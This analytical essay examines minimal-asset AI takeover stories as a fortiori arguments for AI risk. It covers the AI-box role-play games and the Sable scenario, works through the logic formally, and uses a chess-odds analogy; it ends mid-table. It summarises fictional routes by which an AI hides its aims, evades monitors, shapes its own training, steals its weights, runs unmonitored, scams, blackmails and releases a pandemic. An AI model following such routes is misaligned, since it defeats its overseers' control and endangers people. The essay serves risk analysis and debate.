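# Minimal-asset AI takeover stories as a fortiori arguments for AI risk

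## What a minimal-asset takeover story is

A minimal-asset takeover story describes how an artificial intelligence (AI) with almost no money, hardware, legal authority or allies could still gain lasting control over humanity's future. Writers on AI risk use such stories as a fortiori arguments, meaning arguments from a harder case to an easier one. If an AI could take over starting with almost nothing, they argue, then an AI that people have already given money, computers and trust could surely do so too.

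The best-known examples come from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI whose Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) was the first organisation devoted to AI safety. He has told versions of the story since the 2000s, first to readers of his essays and later to the general public. The versions differ in how few assets the AI really has, so some definitions come before the plots.

An AI takeover happens when one or more AIs gain lasting control over humanity's future against human wishes. *AI could defeat all of us combined*, an essay by the researcher Holden Karnofsky on Cold Takes, describes this as AI systems disempowering humans entirely, so that the future has little to do with anything humans value. A takeover doesn't have to cause extinction, although in many of the stories the AI kills everyone.

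Minimal-asset stories argue that an AI could take over the world. Nick Bostrom introduced the term decisive strategic advantage for a lead large enough to make this possible. Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*, quotes Bostrom's criterion of "complete world domination" and adds a weaker notion, a major strategic advantage, which is enough to cause a global catastrophe with ten million or more deaths. An AI could therefore kill millions from a position far too weak for a takeover, including in a failed attempt at one.

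A minimal-asset story begins with an AI that has almost no money, hardware, legal authority or allies and must acquire them. In a resource-rich story, people have already given the AI computing power, money, access or authority when the trouble starts. In Sotala's "gradual takeover", for example, companies, governments and individuals hand one function after another to AI systems because doing so benefits them, until they depend on systems they no longer direct.

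### The confinement objection

To many people, the obvious reply to talk of AI takeover is that a program on a computer can do nothing by itself. Its owners can keep it offline and switch it off if it misbehaves. Yudkowsky presented a classic form of this confinement objection in an imaginary dialogue in 2002. One speaker proposes sealed hardware with a single communications channel to the original programmers, who would release the AI only once convinced it was safe. The other replies that "Humans are not secure" and that a mind well above the human level would simply persuade the programmers to release it, however secure the hardware was.

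Yudkowsky then tested the claim by role play. He played the AI and a volunteer played the gatekeeper in a private text chat lasting at least two hours. If the gatekeeper did not let the AI out, Yudkowsky owed a small sum, $10 in the first run and $20 in the second. Both gatekeepers, Nathan Russell in March 2002 and David McFadzean in July, let him out. Yudkowsky wrote the rules down afterwards but says he had followed them when playing the AI. They forbid real-world bribes and count only a voluntary release, so tricking the gatekeeper into typing the wrong phrase would not win. The evidence is thin. The participants keep the conversations secret, and Yudkowsky himself classes the results as "strictly anecdotal evidence". In *Shut Up and Do the Impossible!* (2008) he reported three further games, for higher stakes, of which he won one and lost two. Still, a sealed box ultimately depends on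 someone refusing to open it, and in three of the five games a merely human persuader got the gatekeeper to do so.

The part of the objection that relies on AI being offline has since lost most of its force, because AI companies connected their systems to the internet themselves. In the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, recall people assuring them that nobody would be foolish enough to do this (*Why is Galvanic depicted as being insufficiently careful?*). Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* dates such assurances to about 2005 and says they no longer deserve an elaborate answer.

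The off switch is harder to dismiss. It works as long as somebody has a reason to use it and the AI runs only on machines that the switch controls. In minimal-asset stories, neither condition holds. The AI hides its aims, so nobody sees a reason to turn it off, and it copies itself to machines that nobody supervises or builds its own. An AI might also find people who want to keep it running. In *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?*, Yudkowsky and Soares cite what happened when OpenAI turned off GPT-4o, a chatbot model that often flattered its users. So many users protested that the company's researchers were surprised, and the model had not tried to recruit them. The episode is good evidence that people easily become attached to an AI, though protesting the loss of a product is very different from helping an AI evade its owners.

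The stories give the AI few assets because of this dispute. Sceptics held that an AI would have no connections and no means of action, so Yudkowsky granted most of that for the sake of argument and tried to show that the AI could win anyway. He does not predict that real systems will start with so little.

### Three stories

Yudkowsky's *That Alien Message* (2008) puts humanity in the position of the AI. In a world where the average IQ is 140, stars begin to change in brightness, timed so that observers on Earth see one change each second. The changes stop after about a month and a half, having delivered 4,194,304 bits, and resume ten years later with what turns out to be the next frame of a moving picture. From these frames, physicists work out the laws of another universe and become reasonably certain that their own world is a simulation on a computer there. The simulation's builders are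 not very bright and are extremely slow compared with the people inside it. The humans study the builders' psychology, pretend to be stupid, and talk them into granting internet access. They then break into servers, pay an unsuspecting helper with stolen money, and use the builders' laboratories to obtain microscopic machines that let them act in the outer world. All this takes half a billion years for the humans but only three days for the builders.

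Most of the essay is about evidence, and the escape comes only at the end. The stated moral is that even Einstein used his observations very inefficiently, and that a better mind could infer far more from scraps of data. The simulated humans start with one another, their own intelligence, a feed of images, and time. In the story, about sixty billion years pass inside the simulation for each year outside. The humans have no money, bodies or friends in the outer world, they know nothing of its physics, and for more than a million years they have no way to reply.

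Fourteen years later, Yudkowsky told much the same story in a few sentences of *AGI Ruin* (2022), his numbered list of reasons to expect that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's, will kill everyone. Point 2 is that a sufficiently powerful mind with even a moderate-capacity channel to the outside world would have little trouble gaining overwhelming power that no longer depends on human infrastructure. In what he calls his "lower-bound model" of how this could happen, the AI gets on to the internet, orders materials by email from commercial laboratories, and bribes or persuades a person who doesn't know an AI is involved to do the one piece of manual work. This produces a crude molecular factory that builds better ones, whose products spread unseen across the planet and kill everybody at the same moment.

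Whether this kind of nanotechnology is feasible is a separate dispute. The words "lower bound" matter for the logic because Yudkowsky means that a powerful enough AI could do at least this much, and might well find something better that no human has thought of. The AI in the passage has great cognitive power, internet access and the use of somebody else's computer, but no laboratory, hands, allies or permission. Yudkowsky does not explain where the money for the bribe comes from.

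The longest of the three stories is the middle part of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A fictional company, Galvanic, has trained an AI named Sable. (The Astral Codex Ten review misnames the company "DeepAI".) According to SuperSummary's study guide to the book, Galvanic runs Sable overnight for sixteen hours on 200,000 GPUs, the chips that do most AI computation, to work on hard mathematical problems, including the then unsolved Riemann hypothesis. Sable has no direct internet access. It devotes about 13,000 parallel lines of thought to the mathematics and the rest to gathering knowledge and refining its own thinking, until its reasoning takes a form that Galvanic's monitoring systems fail to recognise. In the next round of training, the engineers will reinforce whatever thinking accompanied correct answers. Sable therefore solves a few modest theorems while repeating the thoughts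 it wants later versions to have, and the engineers unknowingly train its plan into the product.

Galvanic sells that product to large companies. Copies of Sable on their networks begin to coordinate, and they steal the eight-terabyte file of Sable's weights, the numbers that encode a trained model's abilities. They obtain 2,000 GPUs through theft, fraud, blackmail or diversion and run an unmonitored copy on them. Over the following months, Sable works as a remote freelancer, runs scams, befriends lonely people and sabotages rival AI projects. It later causes a pandemic that leaves humanity dependent on AI for cures and on AI-run robots for labour. About three years after leaving Galvanic's laboratory, it learns to redesign itself, becomes far more intelligent and no longer needs people.

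Yudkowsky and Soares do not present these events as a forecast. In *Resources for Part II* they warn that a chain of individually plausible choices soon becomes very unlikely as a whole, and they rest their case on the claim that many different paths lead to the same end. They also made things harder for Sable than they had to. According to the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Galvanic is relatively cautious "To provide a challenge to Sable", and they expect real companies to blunder sooner and more often. In *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?* they add that Galvanic could have told Sable to improve itself as much as possible, which would have taken the plot almost straight to its last chapter. They thus built a fortiori reasoning into the story, since Sable wins under harder conditions than they expect a real AI to face.

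Sable is nevertheless a mixed case, because it has two beginnings. During the overnight run it is monitored and has no internet access or money, but it has some of the most computing power of any AI in a takeover story. AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a document by the makers of a video version, quotes the book's estimate that a human would need fourteen thousand years to think as many thoughts as Sable has that night, even if each were worth only one word. The escaped copy starts again with one per cent of the GPUs and no legal standing, but it has already done that night's thinking, and other copies of Sable are already at work inside large companies.

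### How much an AI with "nothing" has

Strictly speaking, all of these AIs have some assets. Each has its own capability, which the stories stipulate but which takes a great deal of money to produce in real life. Each also has stored knowledge or the time to acquire it. *AGI Ruin* observes that developers train their systems on terabytes of internet text, so a real AI would start with a long written record of how people and institutions behave. The simulated humans start without such a record and make up for it by studying for half a billion years.

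The AI also needs hardware and electricity. In *That Alien Message* and *AGI Ruin*, its keepers supply both, and they continue to do so because they suspect nothing. The AI needs a channel to people as well, because without one it could have no effect, however intelligent it was. All three plots depend on someone outside reading what the AI writes and acting on it.

The largest hidden asset is the services that anyone can buy. The plan in *AGI Ruin* needs laboratories that fill orders from strangers, a delivery service, a means of payment and a person with a few hours to spare. Sable needs server farms, employers who hire freelancers over video calls, and banks and currencies it can steal from. An equally capable AI on an uninhabited planet would have to build an industry before it could do any of this.

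It is more accurate to say that the AI *owns* nothing but has access, which can let it do a great deal. Yudkowsky and Soares compare an AI on a company's servers with crime bosses who ran their empires from prison. They note that an AI with internet access can do whatever a remote worker or a hacker could do from a computer, and mention a language model that inadvertently brought hundreds of people to a Halloween parade that did not exist. The prison comparison is weak in one respect, because a crime boss goes to prison with an organisation already in place, whereas the AI in a minimal-asset story has to assemble one from strangers, any of whom may talk.

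### The value of a rogue copy

Xu and Shulman (2021), in *Rogue AGI Embodies Valuable Intellectual Property*, argue that an escaped copy of a company's model still has the most valuable asset, the intellectual property embodied in the model, even though it has left behind the company's data centres, bank accounts and lawyers.

In their example a company, Alpha, spends a trillion dollars to create an AI, Alice, and Alice uploads a copy of itself to the internet. In the naive version of the story the copy outcompetes Alpha because it does not pay an "alignment tax", the extra cost of making an AI serve its owner's purposes. Xu and Shulman find this shaky, since Alpha begins with between a hundred and a million times the copy's resources. They compare the copy to an employee with $100 million who turns against a trillion-dollar hedge fund. An employee whose capital doubled every year relative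 to the fund's would still need 13 years to catch up. (A commenter on the post, Hoagy, pointed out that with ordinary investment returns, 10% a year against the fund's 5%, it would take nearly two centuries.)

However, counting only money understates what the employee has if they know the fund's trading strategies. The fund is valuable because it can beat the market, and someone who leaves with that ability may take something closer to 10% of the fund's wealth than 0.01%. The same goes for Alice, whose weights are the product on which Alpha's future revenue depends. The copy could offer the weights to a competitor, Beta. Xu and Shulman assume that a monopoly on the model is worth one to three times its training cost, that competition halves the available profits, and that Beta captures between 10% and 50% of the market. They conclude that the weights are worth between $50 billion and $1.5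 trillion to Beta. Those assumptions actually give an upper figure of $750 billion, but the argument still holds.

The assumption about competition is more fragile. Ben Pace objected that two sellers can undercut each other until very little profit remains, and Xu replied that he was unsure what would happen. The weights are also worth a fortune only while comparable models are scarce. A copy of last year's model would have little to sell if cheap equivalents were on the market. The copy also needs a buyer willing to buy stolen goods from a rogue AI. Donald Hobson objected to the framing, arguing that an AI need not save or trade its way to power if it can steal money or subvert resources that nominally belong to others. On that view, a list of what the copy owns understates its position, even if it includes the weights.

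Sable's theft of its own weights fits this analysis well. Two thousand GPUs are a small fraction of Galvanic's cluster, but Galvanic's whole business is built on the eight-terabyte file of weights. An escaped copy has little cash or hardware, but it holds an asset that could be worth more than most companies.

### A scale of starting positions

If even the AI with the fewest assets has some, it is useful to ask of any takeover story how much the AI has at the start, and of what kind. Sotala distinguishes three ways for an AI to gain autonomy: it can escape, its creators can release it voluntarily, or it can remain officially confined while making the decisions in practice. These three routes and the stories above suggest five starting positions.

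| Starting position | What the AI has | What it still has to get | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed text channel | Its own capability, hardware that its keepers control, someone to talk to | Any contact with the world beyond its keepers | The simulated humans, before they get internet access |
| Internet access | The same, plus strangers to persuade and services to buy | Money, helpers, hardware of its own | The AI in *AGI Ruin* |
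| Escaped copy | Its own weights, machines outside its developer's control | Steady income, legal standing, more computing power | Alice; Sable's unmonitored copy |
| Deployed agent | Hardware, accounts and permissions that a customer provides | Freedom from supervision | Sable on the networks of Galvanic's customers |
| AI running institutions | Budgets, staff and authority | Security against humans who might take them back | Sotala's "gradual takeover" |

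Minimal-asset stories begin in the first three rows and resource-rich stories in the last two. An AI can reach the lower rows without anyone losing control of it. Sotala lists reasons people might release one voluntarily, including commercial pressure, criminal intent, ethical conviction, desperation, and confidence that the system is safe. Yudkowsky and Soares also describe a resource-rich beginning in *Why did you pick this setup?* There is no sudden breakthrough in their story. AI becomes steadily more entangled with the economy and people patch its faults as they appear, until one ordinary day the AIs could cut humanity out if they acted together.

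The order of the rows is only approximate, because assets and freedom do not always increase together. An escaped copy has no supervisor but has to hide, while a deployed agent has far better equipment but a supervisor who may be watching. Sotala's officially confined AI belongs in two rows, because it only advises a corporation, but its advice has never been wrong and no employee will risk their job by going against it. Sable changes rows during its story. It begins on a closed cluster, is released to customers as a product, escapes by stealing a copy of itself, and ends up running the machinery the surviving humans depend on.

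## The inference from no resources to many

Writers on takeover use an old form of argument to reason from an AI that owns nothing to one that runs institutions. Aristotle lists it among the lines of proof in the *Rhetoric* and gives two examples. The first is that if even the gods are not omniscient, human beings certainly aren't. The second is that a man who strikes his father also strikes his neighbours, because people are less likely to hit their fathers than their neighbours.

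An a fortiori argument needs two cases, a ranking of how favourable each is to some outcome, and a finding about one of them. If the outcome occurs in the less favourable case, it also occurs in the more favourable one. For example, a father is the person a man is least likely to hit, so a man who hits his father will hit anyone. Conversely, if the outcome does not occur in the more favourable case, it does not occur in the less favourable one either. The gods are the beings one would most expect to be omniscient, so if they are not, nobody is. The minimal-asset argument resembles the example of the father, since an AI with no money or hardware is the one that people would least expect to take over.

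Taken literally, the principle is too strong, because unlikely things often happen when likelier things do not. A man may hit his father over an inheritance and never hit a neighbour. The inference is safe only if whatever causes the outcome in the hard case is also present in the easy one. In Aristotle's example, that cause might be a violent temper. In the AI argument, it is the AI's capability, which has to be the same in both cases.

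The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle's Rhetoric* cites the argument about the gods as an example of an enthymeme, the deduction that Aristotle put at the centre of persuasion. The speaker starts from opinions the audience already holds and shows that the conclusion follows from them. Tellers of minimal-asset stories have less agreement to start from. Most people will agree that money and computers would help an AI, but many don't believe that an AI without them could win. The writer therefore has to spend most of the plot arguing for this base case, the hardest one, from which the others are supposed to follow.

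### The argument in symbols

Let W be a successful takeover, given that the AI attempts one. Let c be the AI's capability, r its resources, and r₀ the minimal start. P(W | c, r) is then the probability that an attempt succeeds for an AI with that capability and those resources. The argument runs as follows:

- Premise 1, the base case: P(W | c, r₀) ≥ p, where p is some probability high enough to matter.
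- Premise 2, monotonicity: with c fixed, P(W | c, r) never falls as r rises.
- Conclusion: P(W | c, r) ≥ p for every r larger than r₀.

By monotonicity, P(W | c, r) ≥ P(W | c, r₀), and by the base case, P(W | c, r₀) ≥ p, so P(W | c, r) ≥ p. A critic of this conclusion must reject at least one of the two premises. They might deny that intelligence can make up for missing resources, which would undermine the base case, or point to resources that bring closer supervision, which would be an exception to monotonicity.

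Resources come in several kinds, so "larger" has to mean at least as much of every kind. Monotonicity does not rank an escaped copy against a deployed agent, because each has something the other lacks.

The same reasoning applies to the capability threshold, the least capability with which an AI could take over, given the resources it starts with. Here "could take over" means "would succeed with probability at least p". If an AI meets that standard with no resources, an equally capable AI with more resources also meets it. The threshold for a well-supplied AI is therefore no higher than for one with nothing. It may be much lower, but the argument doesn't show how much lower. A story about minds as powerful as the simulated civilisation in *That Alien Message* shows, at best, that equally powerful minds with a bank account would also win. It is no evidence about whether a far weaker system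 with access to a company's payroll would win.

The premises also have no bearing on whether the AI would attempt a takeover. The probability that an AI takes over is the probability that it tries, multiplied by P(W | c, r). If an AI has a one in a thousand chance of trying and would succeed half the time, its chance of taking over is one in two thousand. The case for expecting an attempt rests on separate arguments about the goals AIs acquire in training. A reader could find every step of Sable's escape convincing and still think that real AIs won't want to escape.

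Military analysts have long separated these questions in the same way. In *Techniques of Systems Analysis*, a memorandum for the US Air Force's Project RAND, Kahn and Mann (1957) advised analysts to begin with an enemy's "capabilities and not intentions", because a defence that relies on the enemy's restraint usually deserves little confidence. This advice is sensible when nobody doubts the enemy's hostility. With AI, hostility is half of the dispute, so a high value of P(W | c, r) settles less than a similar figure for a rival air force would.

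### How a small base case fits with a large risk

Suppose an AI starting with nothing would succeed in 2% of its attempts, so p = 0.02. (This figure and those that follow are invented to make the arithmetic easy.) The conclusion is then that a well-supplied AI of the same capability would succeed in at least 2% of attempts. Success rates of 2%, 50% and 99% all satisfy that condition.

Say that the true figure for the supplied AI is 50%. Say also that an AI attempting a takeover has a 10% chance of starting with nothing and a 90% chance of starting well supplied. The overall probability that an attempt succeeds is

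0.1 × 0.02 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.002 + 0.45 = 0.452.

An attempt would thus succeed about 45% of the time, even though an AI that starts with minimal assets nearly always fails. The minimal start contributes 0.002 to the total of 0.452, so a critic who proved that an AI with nothing could never win would lower the total only to 0.450.

An unlikely base case therefore doesn't show that takeover is unlikely without a further premise, either that most AIs will start with nothing or that well-supplied AIs do hardly any better. If the weights in the example were reversed, with 90% on the minimal start, the total would be only 0.068, and the critic's argument would be much stronger.

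If an AI with no resources is unlikely to take over, that is some evidence about AIs that start with more. Someone who expected an AI of a given capability to win from nothing, and then learns that it wouldn't, has reason to think capability turns into power less easily than they had assumed. How much this should lower their estimate for an AI with ample resources depends on why the one without them fails. If it fails because it can't raise money, that hardly matters for an AI that has a budget, but if it fails because people see through its lies, the AI with more resources is likely to have the same problem.

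The example also limits what advocates can claim, because the 50% came from outside the argument. Someone who accepts both premises with p = 0.02 can conclude only that the overall probability is at least 0.02, and would need other evidence to reach 0.452.

### Three meanings of "lower bound"

A lower bound is a value that the true value cannot fall below. In the takeover debate, the term can apply to the AI's starting assets, the methods available to it, or its probability of success, and these are very different claims.

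As a claim about assets, it means r₀ is so small that any real AI will have at least that much. Whether this is true depends on how companies build and run their systems, and it is fairly easy to check. On its own, it is no reason to expect a takeover. The spam filter on a large company's servers is no threat to anyone, though it may well have more hardware and better access than r₀ includes.

Yudkowsky's "lower-bound model" concerns methods. He usually picks nanotechnology because he thinks existing analysis establishes a minimum of what a powerful AI could physically achieve. If a chemist showed that the molecular factory could not work, this particular bound would fail, but the AI might still be able to win some other way.

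The formula gives a lower bound on probability, and that bound needs a number. Describing a particular method can help to supply one, because the AI's chance of winning by that method cannot exceed its overall chance of winning. A plan with ten steps, each with an 80% chance of working if the earlier ones have worked, succeeds with probability 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.11. If the AI had five such plans, independent of one another, and could still try the rest after one failed, the probability that at least one would work would be about 0.43. Real plans would share steps, such as staying undetected, so they would tend to fail together and the figure would be lower. But the calculation supports Yudkowsky and Soares's remark, in the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that an outcome can be "more predictable than the pathway".

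The inference goes wrong when someone establishes one of these bounds and then relies on another. An advocate may point out that real AIs will have far more resources than the AI in the story and conclude that takeover is at least as likely as the story makes it feel. The advocate is right about the resources, but that does not establish a value for p. Another advocate may argue that physics permits the molecular factory and then treat success as probable, but something physically possible can still have a probability very close to zero.

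Critics make the opposite mistake when they show that the factory wouldn't work and conclude that the risk is low. Refuting an argument for a lower bound on the risk doesn't establish an upper bound. Advocates often reply that the AI would find a better method. They may be right, but their confidence then comes from a general view of what intelligence can do rather than from the story.

Even a sound bound on probability can lose its conditions as people repeat it. "An AI this capable, if it tried, would have at least a 2% chance" easily becomes "there is at least a 2% chance of AI takeover". The shorter sentence leaves out the possibility that nobody builds such an AI, or that it never tries.

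### Arguing with a handicap

Giving the AI as little as possible deliberately handicaps it, a technique analysts also use on subjects far from AI. The blog post *An ingenious analyst can often discover exciting and brilliant but “obvious” things* (2017) reprints Kahn and Mann's advice to check whether a disputed recommendation holds up on its opponents' assumptions, and to "bend over backwards to hurt our system and to help the alternative system". If the recommended system still looks better, they say, the analyst is in an excellent position.

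Sometimes the case fails if the analyst makes every concession. Kahn and Mann then suggest a break-even analysis, in which the analyst works out what values of the disputed assumptions would make the options equal and asks the audience whether those values are reasonable. Suppose, in the invented example, that a government would take precautions if it believed that at least 5% of takeover attempts would succeed. With the same weights as before and a 2% success rate for the AI with nothing, the well-supplied AI would have to succeed in (0.05 − 0.002) / 0.9, or about 5.3%, of its attempts. Even if the 2% were zero, the break-even figure would rise only to about 5.6%. The government could therefore set aside the dispute about the AI with nothing and focus on whether an AI with money, hardware and permissions would succeed in more than about one attempt in eighteen.

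Kahn and Mann also tell analysts to separate the assumptions that can take pessimistic values from the few that need reasonable ones. In a minimal-asset story, the writer gives the AI's resources the most pessimistic value available but usually makes its capability as high as the plot requires. A listener may accept the handicap on resources as a generous concession, but the argument then needs support for its assumption about capability.

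Galvanic's caution makes Sable's situation harder without reducing its assets. The company's precautions include AI supervisors and honeypots, which are fake opportunities to misbehave, set up to catch an AI out. Yudkowsky and Soares explain in *Why is Galvanic depicted as being fairly careful?* that without these precautions, readers might think Sable won only because the authors were cynical about AI companies. They add that the most reckless company matters more than the most responsible one, because if three companies hold back and a fourth goes ahead, the fourth builds the superintelligence. Extending the argument from a careful company to a reckless one requires its own monotonicity assumption, that weaker precautions never lower the AI's chances, but few people would dispute it.

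The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* describes the book's story as an "especially slow and comprehensible scenario". A slow takeover gives people more time to notice and respond, so this too counts as a handicap for the AI. However, the stated reason for the slow pace was partly literary, namely that a story in which events moved too quickly would feel less plausible, even if reality can move that fast.

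A thought experiment run as a series of Twitter polls imposes harsher restrictions. The AI is smarter and much faster than humans, is loose on the internet and can copy itself. But it can't improve its own design or invent any fundamentally new technology, and it has to follow a plan that any human could understand. Its plan is to make money, hire people, stop rival AIs from existing, gather power, take control, automate the infrastructure and then kill everyone. The person who ran the polls thinks humanity obviously loses anyway. Among the respondents, who were not a representative sample, 34.1% expected the AI to win and 49.1% expected it not to.

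The respondents objected most often to the step in which the AI stops rivals from existing, and the author agrees that the plan depends on it, since other AIs of similar ability could fight back. With the handicap, the argument no longer needs the doubtful assumption that the AI would invent something extraordinary, but it still depends on another doubtful assumption, that the AI would face no equals.

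Karnofsky limits capability instead. His essay on Cold Takes sets superintelligence aside and argues that AIs no more capable than humans could still win if they quickly came to rival human civilisation in population and resources. His AIs have modest c and enormous r, while the AI in Yudkowsky's stories has enormous c and very little r. Each argument may be right about its own case, but together they do not support the claim that an AI with both modest capability and few resources could take over. A reader who remembers that one writer did without resources and the other without superintelligence could easily come to believe in a takeover that neither has argued for.

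### The mirror argument

Sceptics can run the inference in the other direction, from many resources to none. Aristotle reasoned similarly that if even the gods don't know everything, humans certainly don't. Great powers with armies, treasuries and millions of loyal citizens have tried to conquer the world, and all have failed. The sceptic concludes that an AI without any of those things would be even more likely to fail.

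Let h be the capability of a great power and R its resources. If history shows that P(W | h, R) is at most some small number q, then monotonicity implies that P(W | h, r₀) is also at most q. This argument is as valid as the original and uses the same second premise. But it holds capability fixed, so it shows only that an actor with a great power's capability and almost no resources would be very unlikely to conquer the world, which hardly anyone denies. The AI in the stories is supposed to have far fewer resources than the great power but a capability c well above h. Monotonicity doesn't determine which difference matters more, so P(W | c, r₀) could be large even if P(W | h, R) is tiny.

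The side with fewer resources sometimes wins, contrary to a cruder version of the mirror argument, which assumes that it always loses. Kokotajlo (2020) recounts how Francisco Pizarro arrived in Inca territory in 1532 with 168 Spanish soldiers. Pizarro got near the emperor by promising that he came in peace, then ambushed him and took him hostage, and the emperor's remaining forces nearby backed away. A forecast based only on the size of the two sides would have been wrong. Still, the Incas were in the middle of a civil war and a devastating plague, Pizarro's men had weapons that were new to their opponents, and he was trying to take one empire, not the world. He also had soldiers and guns from the start, so he did not start from r₀.

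The great powers failed largely because would-be conquerors have usually faced other great powers of comparable ability, often several at once. The historical record is therefore more relevant to an AI surrounded by equally capable rivals than to a single AI far ahead of everyone else.

The mirror argument is most persuasive when the sceptic challenges the claim that c is greater than h. A great power employs many thousands of scientists, spies, officers and diplomats, and h has to measure what they can do together. An AI could be cleverer than any one of them and still be less capable than the whole organisation. The mirror argument holds for such an AI, provided that P(W | c, r) also never falls as capability rises. The sceptic's conclusion fails only for an AI that could outperform the organisation by enough to make up for having none of its people, money or weapons.

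## The first premise: intelligence can make up for missing resources

Premise 1 requires that at some level of capability, c, an AI with almost no resources would succeed with probability at least p. It doesn't require intelligence to win every contest. The premise could be true even if nobody could build such an AI, so for the argument to matter in practice, developers must also be able to reach c.

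Nobody can run a takeover as an experiment, so people on both sides of the dispute have used chess as an analogy. A strong player facing a weak one sometimes starts with a piece missing, which is called giving odds. The missing piece stands for a shortage of resources and the difference in skill stands for a difference in capability, so a long enough series of games shows how much extra skill is needed to make up for the missing piece.

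### An amateur against Stockfish

In 2023 the pseudonymous blogger titotal tried to find out what Stockfish 14, one of the strongest chess programs, would have to give up before an ordinary player could beat it (*When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*). On the Elo scale, which measures chess strength, titotal was rated about 1100 and Stockfish about 3549. Under the Elo formula, a player rated d points below the opponent can expect to score 1 / (1 + 10^(d/400)) points per game. For a gap of 2,449, that is about one point every 1.3 million games.

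Removing Stockfish's queen was enough to make a hopeless contest easy for its opponent. Stockfish lost about 90% of the games it played without its queen, half of those without its two bishops, and about 2% of those without a rook. The samples were small, with ten games for the queen, four for the bishops and about fifty for the rook. The opponent lost the first twenty or so of the rook games in a row.

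The amateur won by avoiding gross errors and exchanging pieces whenever possible. By the usual count, in which a queen is worth nine pawns, the amateur began with 39 points against 30, an advantage of 30%. Once both sides had exchanged all their bishops and knights, the count was 27 against 18, an advantage of 50%, and the engine had few pieces left to set traps with. The extra rook helped much less because rooks begin in the corners and usually come into play late. By the time titotal could use it, Stockfish had generally won back most of the difference.

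titotal was answering Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety. Miles had compared humanity's position against a superior AI to that of an amateur against a grandmaster, and thought it pointless to discuss the details of a fight that the amateur was bound to lose. titotal replied that an amateur can win with an extra queen, and that at some level of imbalance the task becomes too hard for any intelligence. This refutes the claim that the cleverer side always wins. Premise 1 is a weaker claim, and it survives unless the AI's starting position is one of those that no reachable intelligence could rescue.

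A material advantage is also worth more to people who know how to use it. titotal quotes Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who has long worked on chess engines. Kaufman estimated that an extra knight is worth around a thousand Elo points to a player of international master strength, one rank below grandmaster, but perhaps fifty to an average eight-year-old, who will soon lose a piece anyway. Similarly, humanity's armies and factories would help it against an AI only as far as people recognised the threat and could coordinate a response.

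One remark in the essay later proved right. After finally winning a game with the extra rook, titotal suggested that a human grandmaster might do better than Stockfish at such odds, because a grandmaster would set traps that titotal was likely to miss.

### Engines that expect mistakes

Volunteers working with Leela Chess Zero, an open-source neural network chess engine, have since built programs that do roughly this. Their first attempts used ordinary networks, which did badly as the handicap grew. According to Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024), the network sometimes played as though its missing bishops were still on the board and neglected the weaknesses left by their absence.

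The developers then trained networks for handicap games. *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (Marcogio9, 2024) describes how they took existing networks and trained them further on games between Leela, playing without a knight, and an engine that imitated strong human players. Kaufman says in *One million games by LeelaOddsBots* that each network trained on 100,000 to 500,000 games. Another developer adds in the same discussion that the two sides never swapped colours. The network therefore learned to predict expert handicap play from one colour and human play from the other, and could look for moves that people tend to answer badly.

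A second improvement was to the search, the process by which an engine looks ahead. In an ordinary search, the engine assumes that its opponent will play the best reply the engine itself can find. When the engine is a queen down, this assumption makes every move look lost, and the longer the engine calculates, the more ways it finds to refute its own traps. *Search-contempt* (Joshi, 2025) changed how the search treats the opponent's moves. After a set number of visits to a position, the search freezes the proportions in which it has been trying the opponent's replies and keeps sampling in those proportions, even if some of the replies turn out to be blunders. The engine still searches its own moves as deeply as before, so it plans carefully while allowing for the opponent's mistakes.

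Joshi compared the two methods in games without a queen against a fixed opponent:

| Positions searched per move | Wins with ordinary search | Wins with search-contempt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23.4% | 36.8% |
| 800 | 35.3% | 57.8% |
| 20,000 | 25.4% | 81.7% |

With ordinary search, giving Stockfish more computation improved its results up to a point and then made them worse. This makes it harder to treat capability as a single quantity c. The extra computation made the engine better at playing perfect opponents, which was not the skill it needed. Success from a poor starting position seems to depend heavily on knowing how the opponent errs. Stockfish had no such knowledge, whereas a language model learns a good deal about how people err from the human writing in its training data.

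### What the new engines can do

The most careful test against people took place in Jerusalem on 29 November 2025. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* reports 31 games in which Leela started without a rook against players with an average rating of 2166, far above any casual player. The humans had 90 minutes each, plus 30 seconds a move, and competed for prize money. Leela moved at blitz speed, the pace of games that last a few minutes, and played up to twelve opponents at once on a home computer. It won 18 games, drew 8 and lost 5, for a performance rating of about 2321 Elo. The organisers suspect that the players were stronger than their ratings, because many were young and improving.

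Most of the humans who lost had not played badly. The website that hosted the games scores a player's accuracy by comparing their moves with Stockfish's choices. Nobody beat Leela with an accuracy below 97%, and some players lost with 90% to 92%. Although they had an extra rook and plenty of time, a few small mistakes were enough to lose the advantage.

Leading grandmasters have mostly played the engine at faster speeds. Hikaru Nakamura, one of the best blitz players in the world, scored 12.5% when Leela played without a knight. Other players in the world's top 50 had done worse against the same version, scoring 4% in 80 games without a win (Kaufman 2025, *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!*). Nakamura expected to do much better when Leela played without a rook, but he lost that match too, despite having the first move in eight of the fourteen games (Kaufman 2025, *Hikaru completes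 trilogy with Leela*).

Leela has even beaten a grandmaster after starting without its queen. Restrepo (2025), in *I toast to LeelaqueenOdds and its creators*, quotes Kaufman's account of four three-minute games against Jaan Ehlvest, a former world number five who was then 63. Ehlvest blamed his defeat mainly on moving faster than he needed to. Nakamura drew a match at the same odds in bullet chess, which is even faster.

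In March 2026 Kaufman offered $300 to the first titled player to finish ahead over 30 consecutive blitz games in which Leela gave up its queen and the human gave up only a knight. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that Leela scored over 86% in the first 300 games against strong opponents. Kaufman then gave the humans an extra second per move, but several grandmasters still failed before Jeffery Xiong, whose blitz rating is above 2700, won the prize.

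| Leela's handicap | Opponent | Time for the human | Leela's wins, draws and losses | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | Aleksandr Lenderman, grandmaster | 15 minutes + 10 seconds a move | 14, 2, 2 | Marcogio9 |
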